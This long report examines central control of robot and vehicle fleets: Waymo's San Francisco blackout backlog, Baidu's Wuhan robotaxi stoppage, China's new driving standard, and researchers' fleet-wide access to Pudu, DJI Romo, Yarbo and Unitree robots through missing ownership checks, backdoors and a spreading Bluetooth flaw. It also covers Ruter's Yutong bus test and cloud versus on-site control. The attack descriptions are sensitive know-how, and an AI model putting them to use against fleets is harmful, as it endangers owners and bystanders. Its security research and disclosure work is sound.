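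The telephone line for reporting stuck cars failed at the same time. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself. SFMTA describes a similar episode in June 2025, before the blackout. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls, and Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor texted. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls took effect after both events.

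The blackout was a different kind of failure from Cruise's, because Waymo's central system was overloaded but not lost. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, so some cars may have lost their link for a while. But Waymo's explanation is that its remote assistants couldn't keep up, and the company still sent the fleet a new instruction that evening.

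### How a backlog stops cars

A simple calculation shows how suddenly such an overload can develop. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can clear 140 a minute. Suppose also that 800 cars are on the road and each drives for an average of D minutes before it has to stop and request help.

As long as the agents keep up, each car alternates between D minutes of driving and half a minute of standing still. The average number of cars stopped at any time is then

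800 × 0.5 / (D + 0.5)

If D is 8 minutes, about 47 cars are stopped. They generate about 94 requests a minute, comfortably within the agents' capacity.

Once the cars ask for help faster than the agents can answer, a line forms and the formula changes. The agents release only 140 cars a minute, and each of those drives for D minutes, so only 140 × D cars can be moving at once. The number stopped is

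800 − 140 × D

If D is 4 minutes, 560 cars are moving and 240 are stopped. Of the stopped cars, 70 are getting help and 170 are waiting for it.

| Minutes driven between requests | Requests answered per minute | Cars stopped at any time | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94 | 47 | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 123 | 62 | 30 seconds |
| 4 | 140 | 240 | 1 minute 43 seconds |
| 3 | 140 | 380 | 2 minutes 43 seconds |

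More frequent requests make little difference until D, the time between requests, falls to about 5.2 minutes. After that, each further one-minute drop stops another 140 cars. A fleet could cope well for hours, as Waymo's did, and its operator would then have very little warning before many more cars stopped.

The operator could take cars off the road. With D at 4 minutes, 70 agents can keep up with 630 cars, so removing 170 of the 800 would eventually clear the line. Doubling the agents would cut the number of stopped cars to about 89. Waymo has used a third option, making the cars ask less often. It told the regulator that it can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation at dark signals. It has also added an alert that warns staff when such requests suddenly increase.

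The numbers in this example are assumptions, and they don't fit Waymo's published figures very well. Even if all 7,000 crossings had taken place in the six hours before the suspension, they would have averaged only about 19 a minute. If each crossing had required one request and each request had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents could easily have handled them. The real peak may have been very sharp, or the agents may have needed much longer than 30 seconds. Fewer than 70 agents may have been available, because they also serve Waymo's other cities. The cars may also have sent requests about many things besides dark signals, such as the traffic jams around them.

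*On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests another possibility. Smith has seen robotaxi companies sort and assign requests badly, which can increase delays much more than a shortage of agents alone would. He also noticed that some stopped Waymos were blocking others, so an agent might have to free one car before the next could move. The calculation leaves out this blocking because it treats every car as independent.

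### Baidu's cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin Global. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 cars in the city by late 2024, so 100 would be a tenth of the fleet or less. Many of the others may have been parked, the fault may have affected only part of the system, or the count may be too low.

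Police said nobody was hurt, although videos showed other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. His car had stopped on an elevated ring road, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by.

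Another passenger pressed the emergency button several times, but the call disconnected each time. He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). However, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes a rider's account of reaching an agent through an emergency call within seconds, hearing that there was a network fault, and getting out.

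The police gave only a preliminary finding of "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. "System failure" could mean a fault in Baidu's servers, in the network, or in software on the cars.

Press accounts have been more specific. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology column, states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk stop. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, inferred something similar. He told Wang that when so many cars stop together, a broken link to the back-end system is a more likely cause than a failure of the driving software. Messages to passengers about a network problem also point that way. But analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) thought a flaw in the system's algorithms was also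 possible. A bad software version could stop many cars at once too.

As of September 5, Baidu had not publicly explained the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised in April to publish its findings. In August Baidu updated its terms of service to list network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures among the risks that riders accept, but the list does not show which of them, if any, was the cause.

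The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, which kept robotaxi companies from enlarging their fleets, starting new tests or entering more cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). The authorities were granting permission again by late July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). In early August, Apollo Go returned to three of Wuhan's outer districts after a four-month suspension. Riders in one district got cars without trouble, but some in another waited a long time and found none available.

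### Whether stopping is the safe response

The case for stopping is strongest for a single car. If its software can't interpret an intersection, or nobody can supervise it, a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one that keeps driving. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily called the Wuhan stoppage a deliberate safety strategy, probably triggered by the cars' own self-checks. The injury record gives some support to the view that stopping is safer. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and WIRED found that Cruise's lost connections had apparently caused only inconvenience.

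The argument is weaker for a whole fleet, because each stopped car makes the road more dangerous or less useful for everyone else. Chinese commentators made this point after Wuhan, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*. Stopping can be the right choice for one car and still create a new hazard when dozens of cars do it at once. The ambulance's 40-minute delay in San Francisco is an example, and crash statistics would not include it.

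Zhu argued that the Wuhan cars should have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic lanes. Smith thinks the industry defines a minimal-risk stop too loosely, and he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard. A car that pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably hasn't made a minimal-risk stop. It might then belong in a lower category of automation, in which the car relies on a person to take over.

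Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, blamed Waymo's management more than its cars. He told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. This is consistent with the queue calculation, in which removing some of the cars early would have prevented most of the line from forming. Waymo could have stopped accepting new trips without ending current ones early and leaving riders on dark streets. Koopman worries more about an earthquake, when thousands of robotaxis might block roads needed for escape and rescue.

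Remote staff exist to help when the cars' own system doesn't respond as it should, Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, told Reuters in the article that Insurance Journal carried. She wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA has asked California for similar requirements, with emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test with city agencies.

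Backup staff would have helped in San Francisco but would have done little for Cruise on May 18, because even extra agents can't help a car they can't reach. The remedy for that kind of failure has to be on board the car.

### China's new standard

In June 2026, Chinese officials finished the draft of a mandatory national standard for automated driving. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the draft requires the car's own system to respond reasonably rather than leave the problem to remote staff, according to 数智研究社.

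The government issued the final version, GB 44721-2026, on July 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers passenger and freight vehicles at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, which includes robotaxis and requires no such person within the car's operating area. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, and the standard sets out when and how a car must make a minimal-risk stop, according to 央视新闻's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

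The official announcement doesn't mention the clause about failed communication. TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance, so it probably still includes the clause in some form. The new standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. It had not yet taken effect as of late November, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

The standard's effect will depend largely on what inspectors accept as a reasonable response. If stopping in a lane qualifies, the Wuhan cars might have passed. If a car has to reach the roadside or finish its trip, companies will need to build more capability into their cars, making them less dependent on the central system. The standard provides for checks of manufacturers' safety documents, simulations, and tests on tracks and public roads. A track test of one disconnected car would show whether it pulls over properly, but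 not whether a hundred could find room on the same ring road.

Shanghai has added local staffing rules, which took effect on October 30. A company must send someone to an immobilized driverless test or demonstration car within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer per car or, with official approval, one for every three cars. At the looser ratio, the 800 cars in the queue example would have about 267 officers, who could keep up as long as each car drove for at least a minute between requests. This staffing is an expensive way to protect against overload, and it wouldn't restore a broken link.

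### What an outage can reveal about command

After the Wuhan incident, Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) argued that centralized cloud systems make robotaxis especially vulnerable to mass shutdowns. Cruise's outages are strong evidence for this. The San Francisco incident is weaker evidence, because the problem there was too few people to answer questions. Wuhan supports the argument only if press accounts of a lost cloud link are correct.

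Even Cruise's outages show only that its cars depended on a server, not that an intruder could have used the server to drive them. The evidence that Cruise's staff could move the cars is WIRED's description of their steering tool, which also stopped working.

An intruder could still exploit this dependence. If a fleet's cars stop as a safety response whenever they lose their server, someone could stop the fleet just by crashing the server or blocking its messages, without a password or the ability to send a valid order. The intruder could jam streets this way, but could not choose where the cars stop or send them anywhere else.

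Failures at shared cloud and satellite providers are harder to interpret. AWS had a major outage in October 2025, but there doesn't seem to be solid public evidence that it stopped robots on any warehouse floor. A lack of reports isn't good evidence that they all kept working, so it's hard to use the outage to judge how much warehouse robots depend on a distant cloud. If a warehouse's robots did keep receiving jobs throughout, its dispatch software probably ran on site or with another provider.

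Some military drone boats receive their orders over Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. If an outage left such boats drifting, it would show that they needed the link, but not that SpaceX could give them orders, because a company can block the encrypted messages it carries without being able to forge them.

A company's response to an outage can be better evidence that it commands its fleet than the outage itself. During the blackout, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over, demonstrating a power that a server crash could not have revealed. Waymo can now also mark a region as blacked out, which is another central command because it changes how every car in the region approaches a dark signal. This should prevent a repeat of December's backlog, but it also gives the center one more way to influence the cars. A false blackout warning might make them cross dark intersections with less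 human checking, though presumably they would still obey any working signal.

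## What security tests showed about command over whole fleets

Between August 2025 and May 2026, three security researchers reported getting into systems that controlled thousands of other people's machines. The machines were Pudu's delivery and cleaning robots, DJI's Romo robot vacuums, and yard robots from Yarbo, whose tracked machine can carry a mower, a snowblower or other tools.

All three fleets had much the same fault. The company's server checked that a user was genuine but not that the machine was theirs.

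### The missing ownership check

If a hotel's door locks check only that the hotel issued the key card, a guest who has paid for one room can open all the others with their own card. The hotel has authentication but no authorization, because it never checks which room the guest may enter.

NIST's *CVE-2026-7368 Detail* (2026), an entry in the American government's database of security flaws, classes Yarbo's fault as "Missing Authorization". According to the entry, Yarbo's app contained login details that all its users shared, but even after Yarbo removed them, one stolen customer account could still have given an attacker access to the whole fleet.

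Encryption doesn't solve the problem either. DJI stressed that the Romo's messages were always encrypted on their way to its servers, which protects them from eavesdroppers. But Sammy Azdoufal, who made the Romo flaw public, was a customer with a valid login, and the server sent him other customers' data in readable form.

If 7,000 people own one vacuum each, a server that checks ownership lets each person control only their own machine, which allows 7,000 pairings of person and machine. Without the check, each person can control all 7,000 machines, which allows 49 million pairings. An intruder needs only one account, and can get one by buying a vacuum.

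DJI and Yarbo both passed messages through a broker, as VDA 5050 warehouses do, so a warehouse could make the same mistake by setting account permissions carelessly. But an intruder would first have to reach the site's broker, which may not be on the internet, and could often reach only that site's robots through it.

### What the researchers demonstrated

| | Pudu robots, August 2025 | DJI Romo, February 2026 | Yarbo, May 2026 |
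|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the flaw | BobDaHacker | Sammy Azdoufal, though DJI says it found the flaw first | Andreas Makris |
| Machines within reach | Possibly every connected robot, but nobody counted | About 7,000 in 24 countries | Over 11,000 located |
| Best demonstration | Requests to Pudu's server | Live data from thousands of vacuums | Driving other people's robots from Germany |
| Mostly inferred | Disrupting restaurants and hospitals | Driving thousands of strangers' vacuums | Starting the blades, or commanding the whole fleet |
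| Time to repair | At most 17 days from the first report | About two weeks from DJI's own discovery | A day to cut off remote access, until June for the ownership check |

The evidence is thinnest for Pudu. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reported that anyone with a valid login could list a shop's robots, see their past jobs, change their settings and send them on new jobs. The post does not describe any robot in a real restaurant or hospital moving in response to such a command. Its most alarming scenarios are imagined, such as a robot with arms that takes documents from an office and leaves with them by elevator. It also puts the number of Pudu's robots in the hundreds of thousands, but the company had shipped only about 130,000 by the following July.

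The Romo case began when Azdoufal wanted to drive his new vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes a live demonstration on February 10, in which his laptop logged about 6,700 devices and more than 100,000 of their messages in nine minutes. Including DJI's home power stations, which used the same servers, the total was over 10,000 devices.

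The reporter wondered whether the AI tool had invented the robots, so he gave Azdoufal the serial number of a vacuum a colleague had been reviewing. Azdoufal could see that the vacuum was cleaning the living room with 80 percent of its battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. This is strong evidence that one customer could watch a whole fleet.

The evidence of command is weaker. Azdoufal said he had tested remote driving with a friend, but by the time of the demonstration DJI had blocked him from driving the colleague's vacuum or using its camera and microphone. DroneXL (2026) predicted that Congress would soon see footage of him "remotely driving strangers' vacuums", but The Verge did not see him do this.

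Yarbo is the clearest case of physical control. *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* (Hollister, 2026) describes how Makris took over a robot mowing a field in upstate New York and steered it with an on-screen joystick while Hollister watched over video. Hollister then lay down in front of a mower at the California home of a Yarbo owner who had agreed to a test. Makris, nearly 6,000 miles away, drove the 200-pound machine onto Hollister's chest, then drove it off. The blades were not spinning, and the robot was in reverse so that its treads would reach him first.

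Makris also said that an intruder could start the blades and release the emergency stop after someone had pressed it. Hollister doesn't describe a live test of either. If Makris is right about the emergency stop, Yarbo's protection is much weaker than Omron's, whose factory robot a person has to restart by hand. Yarbo later called Makris's core technical findings accurate, though it didn't confirm each claim. CISA's *Yarbo Android/iOS Mobile Application and Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency, says only that an attacker could "potentially send operational commands to the robot fleet".

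None of the three researchers commanded a whole fleet at once, and access to 11,000 robots would not by itself let an intruder use them well. Makris steered one robot at a time while watching its camera, which nobody could do with thousands at once. However, a short script could probably send them all a simple order, such as to stop. Pudu's robots find their own way to a destination, so an intruder could send one to the wrong room without knowing how to drive it. To do more than cause a nuisance, the intruder would need to know the building and what the robot was carrying.

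Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, argues that AI tools help people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. Azdoufal's case only partly supports this. He said he isn't a security professional, but Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) calls him a software engineer.

There is little evidence that anyone misused these three flaws. DJI told The Verge that nearly all the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". That is DJI's reading of its own records. Hackers have misused other home robots, however. In 2024 they took over vacuums made by Ecovacs, another Chinese company, and used them to chase pets and shout racist slurs.

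### Why researchers find weak targets

Which robots researchers test depends partly on what they can buy. A Romo costs about $2,000 and a Yarbo about $5,000, so a researcher can buy one and examine it at home, but nobody can buy an account at Waymo's operations center. In *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, the security expert Schneier (2026) responded to the Romo news by writing "The IoT is horribly insecure, but we already knew that" (the IoT, or internet of things, means everyday devices connected to the internet).

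Three bad cases are weak evidence of how often warehouse or robotaxi platforms have the same fault. Pudu is the closest to an industrial case, since its customers are businesses, but even there an ordinary login was enough. According to TechSpot, Makris found Yarbo's robots at businesses, university campuses and government buildings as well as in private gardens.

Tests that compare several brands are less affected by this kind of selection. The Verge cites South Korean government tests from 2025, which found that one Dreame vacuum could let hackers watch through its camera and that an Ecovacs and a Narwal model could expose photos. Samsung and LG vacuums scored high, and a Roborock did fine. So weak security isn't universal even among home robots, although the flaws The Verge mentions involved access to cameras and photos, not command of a fleet.

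Security certificates don't help a buyer much in judging whether someone could command a whole fleet. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* lists three for the Romo, including one based on a European standard for connected home devices. DJI doesn't explain whether any of the assessments checked which customers' machines a valid login could reach.

### Repairs through the same central channel

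A missing ownership check on a server is easier to fix than a fault in the robots, because the company can add the check in one place and protect every machine, including those that are switched off. DJI's customers didn't have to do anything. By the morning after the demonstration, Azdoufal's program could no longer find any vacuums, including his own.

DJI sent out a first patch on February 8, but it didn't reach all of its servers. On February 10 a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed the reporter thousands of vacuums still sending in their data. DJI finished a second patch that day and later admitted that the first had been incomplete.

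DJI says it discovered the flaw itself in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. DroneDJ (2026) notes that this differs from the researcher's account, and Azdoufal told The Verge he doesn't believe it. If DJI is right, it responded without public pressure, but it also knew about the flaw for about two weeks before closing it. Azdoufal also found at least two other problems. One let owners see their own vacuum's video without its PIN, and The Verge agreed not to describe the other until DJI had fixed it. On February 17, DroneXL reported that DJI had promised a fix within weeks.

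BobDaHacker first accused Pudu of ignoring the problem until its revenue was at risk. The researcher had written to Pudu's sales, support and technical teams on August 12, and to more than 50 employees on August 21, but Pudu did not reply. The researcher then contacted large customers, including Skylark, which has over 7,000 restaurants in Japan. Pudu answered within 48 hours and fixed the flaws two days later.

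On September 3, after a video meeting with Pudu, BobDaHacker corrected the post. According to the correction, Pudu had not received the first emails to sales and support, began working on a fix as soon as it saw the report through other channels, and waited to reply until the fix was ready. BobDaHacker called this a communication breakdown and wrote, "I was wrong to assume malice". The correction relies on what Pudu said in the meeting, so it isn't independent proof of the timeline. BobDaHacker didn't withdraw any of the technical findings in the correction. Pudu has since set up an email address for security reports.

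Yarbo's robots had a built-in backdoor that let the company's engineers get into any of them over the internet, and all the robots shared the same administrator password. When Makris first raised this, Yarbo told him that his robot was "completely secure and under your exclusive control". The company later changed its position more than once.

On May 8, the day after publication, Yarbo co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann apologized. Yarbo (2026) said it had temporarily switched off the remote connections and reset the passwords. It planned to restore remote access for authorized staff, who would need the owner's permission, and to gradually start logging their visits. Hollister (2026), in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, pointed out that Yarbo had already falsely claimed that only authorized employees could use the backdoor. Malwarebytes' *Yarbo responds to robot flaws that could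 mow down their owners* (2026) praised the company's openness but criticized it for keeping the backdoor.

The next day Yarbo defended the decision, arguing that without remote access it couldn't help customers as quickly. By May 11 it had backed down. Kohlmann told Hollister (2026), in *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, that owners who want remote help will be able to install a temporary connection, and that other robots should have none. Owners may find this hard to check, because Yarbo is also giving each robot its own administrator password and won't share it with them. Yarbo's two later progress reports don't mention the optional connection.

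The ownership check took longer. In mid-May, Yarbo (2026) reported that the old shared passwords no longer worked, but that it was still building separate login details for each robot. In June, Yarbo announced that users and devices could exchange messages only with machines they owned or had permission to use. By then, someone besides Makris had reported the fault. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-10557* (2026) credits Markus Lassfolk, of the security company Truesec, with reporting it to CISA.

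Yarbo had to deliver some of its fixes to the robots as over-the-air updates. By May 11 it had sent them to the first 1,000 machines, less than a tenth of those Makris had located. Owners who had taken their robots offline for safety had to reconnect them to get the updates. Earlier updates sent through the same channel had contributed to the problem by restoring the factory password on any robot whose owner had changed it.

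### Unitree's robots and attacks without a central platform

Unitree, a Chinese company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots, had two quite different weaknesses. Makris found both with Kevin Finisterre, another security researcher.

One weakness was in a remote-access service preinstalled on the Go1 robot dog. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found the service's web interface could see where the dogs were and watch through the cameras of any that were online. An intruder could also take full control of any dog that still had its factory password. The researchers tested this only on each other's robots. They found that dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point.

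Unitree replied that another company provided the service, that hackers had illegally obtained a management key for it, and that Unitree had shut it down. It said such services were common in robots. Makris said he couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to create a way to spy on customers or had just designed the product badly.

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes the other weakness, a flaw in the short-range Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. It affected two models of robot dog and two of humanoid, and gave an intruder within range complete control of a robot without involving a server. Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could then find and infect others nearby. The attack they published only restarts a robot, so the spread between robots is an inference from how the flaw works.

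An attacker can therefore take over a fleet without capturing its central platform. This kind of attack is slower and patchier than one through a server, because the robots have to come near each other. It might quickly infect fifty robots in the same building, but it wouldn't pass between robots in separate cities. Cutting the building's internet connection wouldn't stop the spread.

It could also be harder to repair. Makris warned that an intruder could plant software that secretly stops a robot from installing updates, leaving the maker no way to fix it remotely. The researchers contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public in September, after it stopped answering them in July. On September 29 Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to switch off Bluetooth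 in the meantime and connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. He also said researchers focus on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get.

### Ruter's test of Yutong buses

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding area, had experts examine two electric buses from its fleet inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. The buses were a new one from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. The experts checked whether the cameras could be used for spying and whether someone could affect the buses from outside.

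Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive over-the-air updates. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* says this gave the maker direct access to each bus for updates and diagnostics. Yutong could also reach the system that controls the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that "in theory" the maker could stop a bus or put it out of action.

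Ruter doesn't report that anyone stopped a bus this way, in the mountain or on the road. Some news reports made stronger claims. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", and TVP World that the buses' software and power systems could be controlled from abroad. If Yutong could cut the power, it still couldn't steer or drive a bus that way, but it could cause a lot of disruption. Ruter runs about 300 Chinese-built electric buses and Norway has about 850 from Yutong, according to newmobility.news' *Worries about Chinese Yutong buses' remotely operated 'kill switch'* (2025).

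Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the unit that handles the data connection has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said it installs updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions.

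The two accounts agree about steering, which Ruter never claimed Yutong could control. They conflict over the power supply. A demonstration with both sides present could probably settle that disagreement, but *Norway stages European 'Cyberbus-Gate'*, an article in the trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, reports that Ruter did not involve Yutong before, during or after the test.

The comparison between the buses is weak evidence about Chinese vehicles in particular, because the Dutch bus was also three years older. Sustainable Bus attributes the risk to over-the-air updating, which other makers are also adopting, including Mercedes for its new eIntouro. The experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and its provider has since fixed them. Such a flaw could have affected several makers' vehicles at once.

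Ruter's initial finding was that the cameras on both buses had no internet connection. Its later *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) says that the cameras do send pictures over the internet, but only to the companies that operate the buses.

Removing the SIM card would block remote deactivation but also disable other connected services the buses need, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses*. Ruter chose a less drastic measure instead, using the only route between the Yutong bus's critical systems and the outside world, where it can monitor signals and delay them before they reach the bus. This gives Ruter time to inspect an update, though it could also hold up an urgent repair. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely connected. It planned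 to test more vehicles in 2026.

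## How central control compares with on-site and air-gapped control

Ruter's checkpoint on its Yutong bus is a compromise between giving the maker free access and cutting the maker off. Owners of robots and drones face the same choice. Their choice affects how far an attacker could reach through a captured platform, what the machines do when a link breaks, and how soon anyone can repair a fault.

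### Four places to run the platform

A maker's cloud, such as the public version of FlightHub 2, is a platform that the machines' maker runs for its customers. In an operator's cloud, the company that uses the machines runs the platform on remote servers that it owns or rents. Waymo fits this description best, although it also writes its cars' driving software. An on-premises server is located at the site, and air-gapped control has no outside connection.

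| | Maker's cloud | Operator's cloud | On-premises server | Air-gapped control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command reach | Potentially every connected machine of that make | One operator's machines at all its sites | Usually one site | One site, and only from inside it |
| If the outside link fails | No new orders, so machines finish their jobs, go home or stop | The same | Work continues, but remote support stops | Nothing changes |
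| Speed of repair | Fastest, since one server fix covers every customer | Fast, once the operator has the fix | Slower, since each site has to install it | Slowest, since someone has to carry it in |
| Cost | Low at first, then fees | Remote servers and staff | Servers, licenses and staff at each site | The same, plus checks on everything carried in |
| Who can intrude | Anyone who captures the maker's or cloud provider's accounts | Anyone who captures the operator's or provider's accounts, or tampers with the maker's updates | Anyone on the site's network or support link, or who tampers with updates | Insiders, visitors, and anyone who tampers with what they carry in |

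These are typical cases, but a neglected server in a warehouse closet can easily be less secure than a well-run cloud. Ali and colleagues note that a cloud customer has to trust the cloud provider, the software's suppliers and the barriers between customers on the same servers, whereas with older networked controllers trust centered on the plant's owner and its network. They also note that many local controllers have limited maintenance and weak security, which is one reason companies turn to the cloud.

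A maker still has influence over an air-gapped fleet because it writes the software, but that influence is slow and depends on someone at the site agreeing to install the next version.

Central and on-site control also differ in cost and response time. *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (Tahir and Parasuraman, 2025) describes cloud computing as highly scalable, with cheap storage, but slow to respond because the servers are far away. Computers near the robots respond faster, but the site may need specialized equipment. A company with one warehouse might find the two options similar in price, but on-site control would require a company with 300 warehouses to buy and maintain 300 sets of equipment.

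Some fleets cannot choose freely among the four. California requires a communication link to each driverless car, so a robotaxi company there could not air-gap its cars. The company could still make its cars less dependent on the link, as China's new standard appears to require.

### Factory robots that run from a cabinet

Most factory robot arms are controlled locally. A cabinet near each arm holds the electronics that power its motors and a computer that stores its program. Another industrial computer usually coordinates the production line and signals the arm when to start. Neither computer needs the internet, so the arms can keep working if the factory loses its outside connection. An intruder who wanted to control every arm in a factory would have to get into each cabinet, or into the computers that coordinate the arms, and would still have no control over other factories.

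Robot makers' instructions reinforce this separation. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Requirements* tells customers to allow no incoming connections to the robot from neighboring networks and to restrict outgoing connections to the few the robot needs. It also asks them to lock doors, replace the default password, and remove unused network services. These rules show what the company considers safe, but not how many customers comply.

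Isolating a factory robot from outside networks also limits the support it can get. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, sells a monitoring service called Zero Down Time that checks a robot's gears and motors for wear and warns of a failure weeks ahead. Customers can run it in FANUC's cloud or on a server in the factory. According to FANUC (2025), the factory version has no connection to external networks and keeps all the data on site, but FANUC's service staff can't analyze that data. The cloud version can also cover many factories at once. The factory version needs a more powerful computer, with at least 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, compared with 6 cores and 8 gigabytes for the machine that collects data for the cloud.

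The isolated factory's loss is hard to measure. FANUC reported in July 2025 that the service had over 40,000 connected robots and had prevented more than 4,000 stoppages, or about one for every ten robots. Five months later, FANUC America's *ZDT (Zero Down Time)* gave lower worldwide figures of over 35,000 robots and over 2,000 stoppages. The American brochure may have used older numbers. Neither brochure explains how FANUC knows that a stoppage would have happened, or gives separate figures for the cloud version and the factory version, which can also predict failures.

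The 40,000 figure also doesn't measure how many robots a central platform can command. Both brochures describe a service that reads data and sends warnings, and neither lists a way to start or move a robot. Even if all 40,000 robots had a cloud connection, they would be less than 1 percent of the five million industrial robots IFR counts, though other makers have similar services.

FANUC America describes the cloud link as "outbound only", which means that the factory's side has to open the connection and outsiders can't. But replies normally travel back over the open connection, so this protects less than a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction.

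### FlightHub 2 on the customer's own servers

DJI sells much the same drone software in cloud and on-premises versions, which allows a closer comparison. It released the on-premises version of FlightHub 2 in June 2025 and says it can run fully offline in a closed network (DJI, 2025). When it does, the customer's data stays on the customer's network, and DJI's cloud has no part in dispatching the drones.

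The name "on-premises" doesn't guarantee local control, because DJI also lets customers install that version on a third-party cloud, where it works as an operator's cloud. A buyer who wants local control has to ask where the server is and what it connects to.

heliguy's *DJI FlightHub 2 comparison guide*, by a British company that sells and installs the platform, lists what customers give up. The on-premises version has no text-message alerts for critical faults, no one-click diagnosis of docks and no live weather. It can't unlock DJI's restricted flight zones, and customers have to import their own map and elevation data. The dock still has its own wind and rain sensors, so the missing weather service is probably more of an inconvenience than a danger. The missing alerts could matter more, because many docks stand at sites with no staff.

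The on-premises version brings some improvements, including automatically turning a flight's pictures into a map and connecting much more deeply to customers' own systems. DJI (2026) says the number of programming interfaces has grown from 67 to more than 300, including ones for flight missions and device management. Each interface is useful to customers' programmers, but presumably also to an intruder who gets into the same network.

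DJI's on-premises version supports up to 200 devices, according to heliguy, and a 3-kilogram portable server with the software already installed supports 20. DJI's Business cloud package has no such limit. The caps limit how many devices someone could command with one stolen administrator account, but DJI set them as license terms rather than as a security measure. A customer who used the same password on several servers would lose that benefit.

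The biggest drawback of on-site control is probably slow repair. heliguy explains in a separate guide that on-premises customers receive drone firmware as offline packages and install it themselves. Upgrading the platform takes about 20 minutes on average, according to DroneDJ's *DJI FlightHub 2 On-Premises gets major enterprise upgrade*, but only for customers who are one version behind. Anyone further behind needs a full upgrade, and DJI acknowledges that this kind of work has "depended heavily on expert knowledge". The basic license includes upgrades for one year, and then customers have to pay for more.

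DJI could fix the Romo flaw on its own servers. If the same flaw were in the on-premises platform, every customer would have to install the fix, and some might not hear about it for months. But an intruder who found the flaw would have to get into each customer's network separately to exploit it.

### Shared servers for a factory's robots

Local control doesn't require a separate computer for every robot. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which all the robots in a factory share one pool of powerful processors over the factory's network. The robots run on foundation models, large AI models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most of the team works at NVIDIA, which makes the processors.

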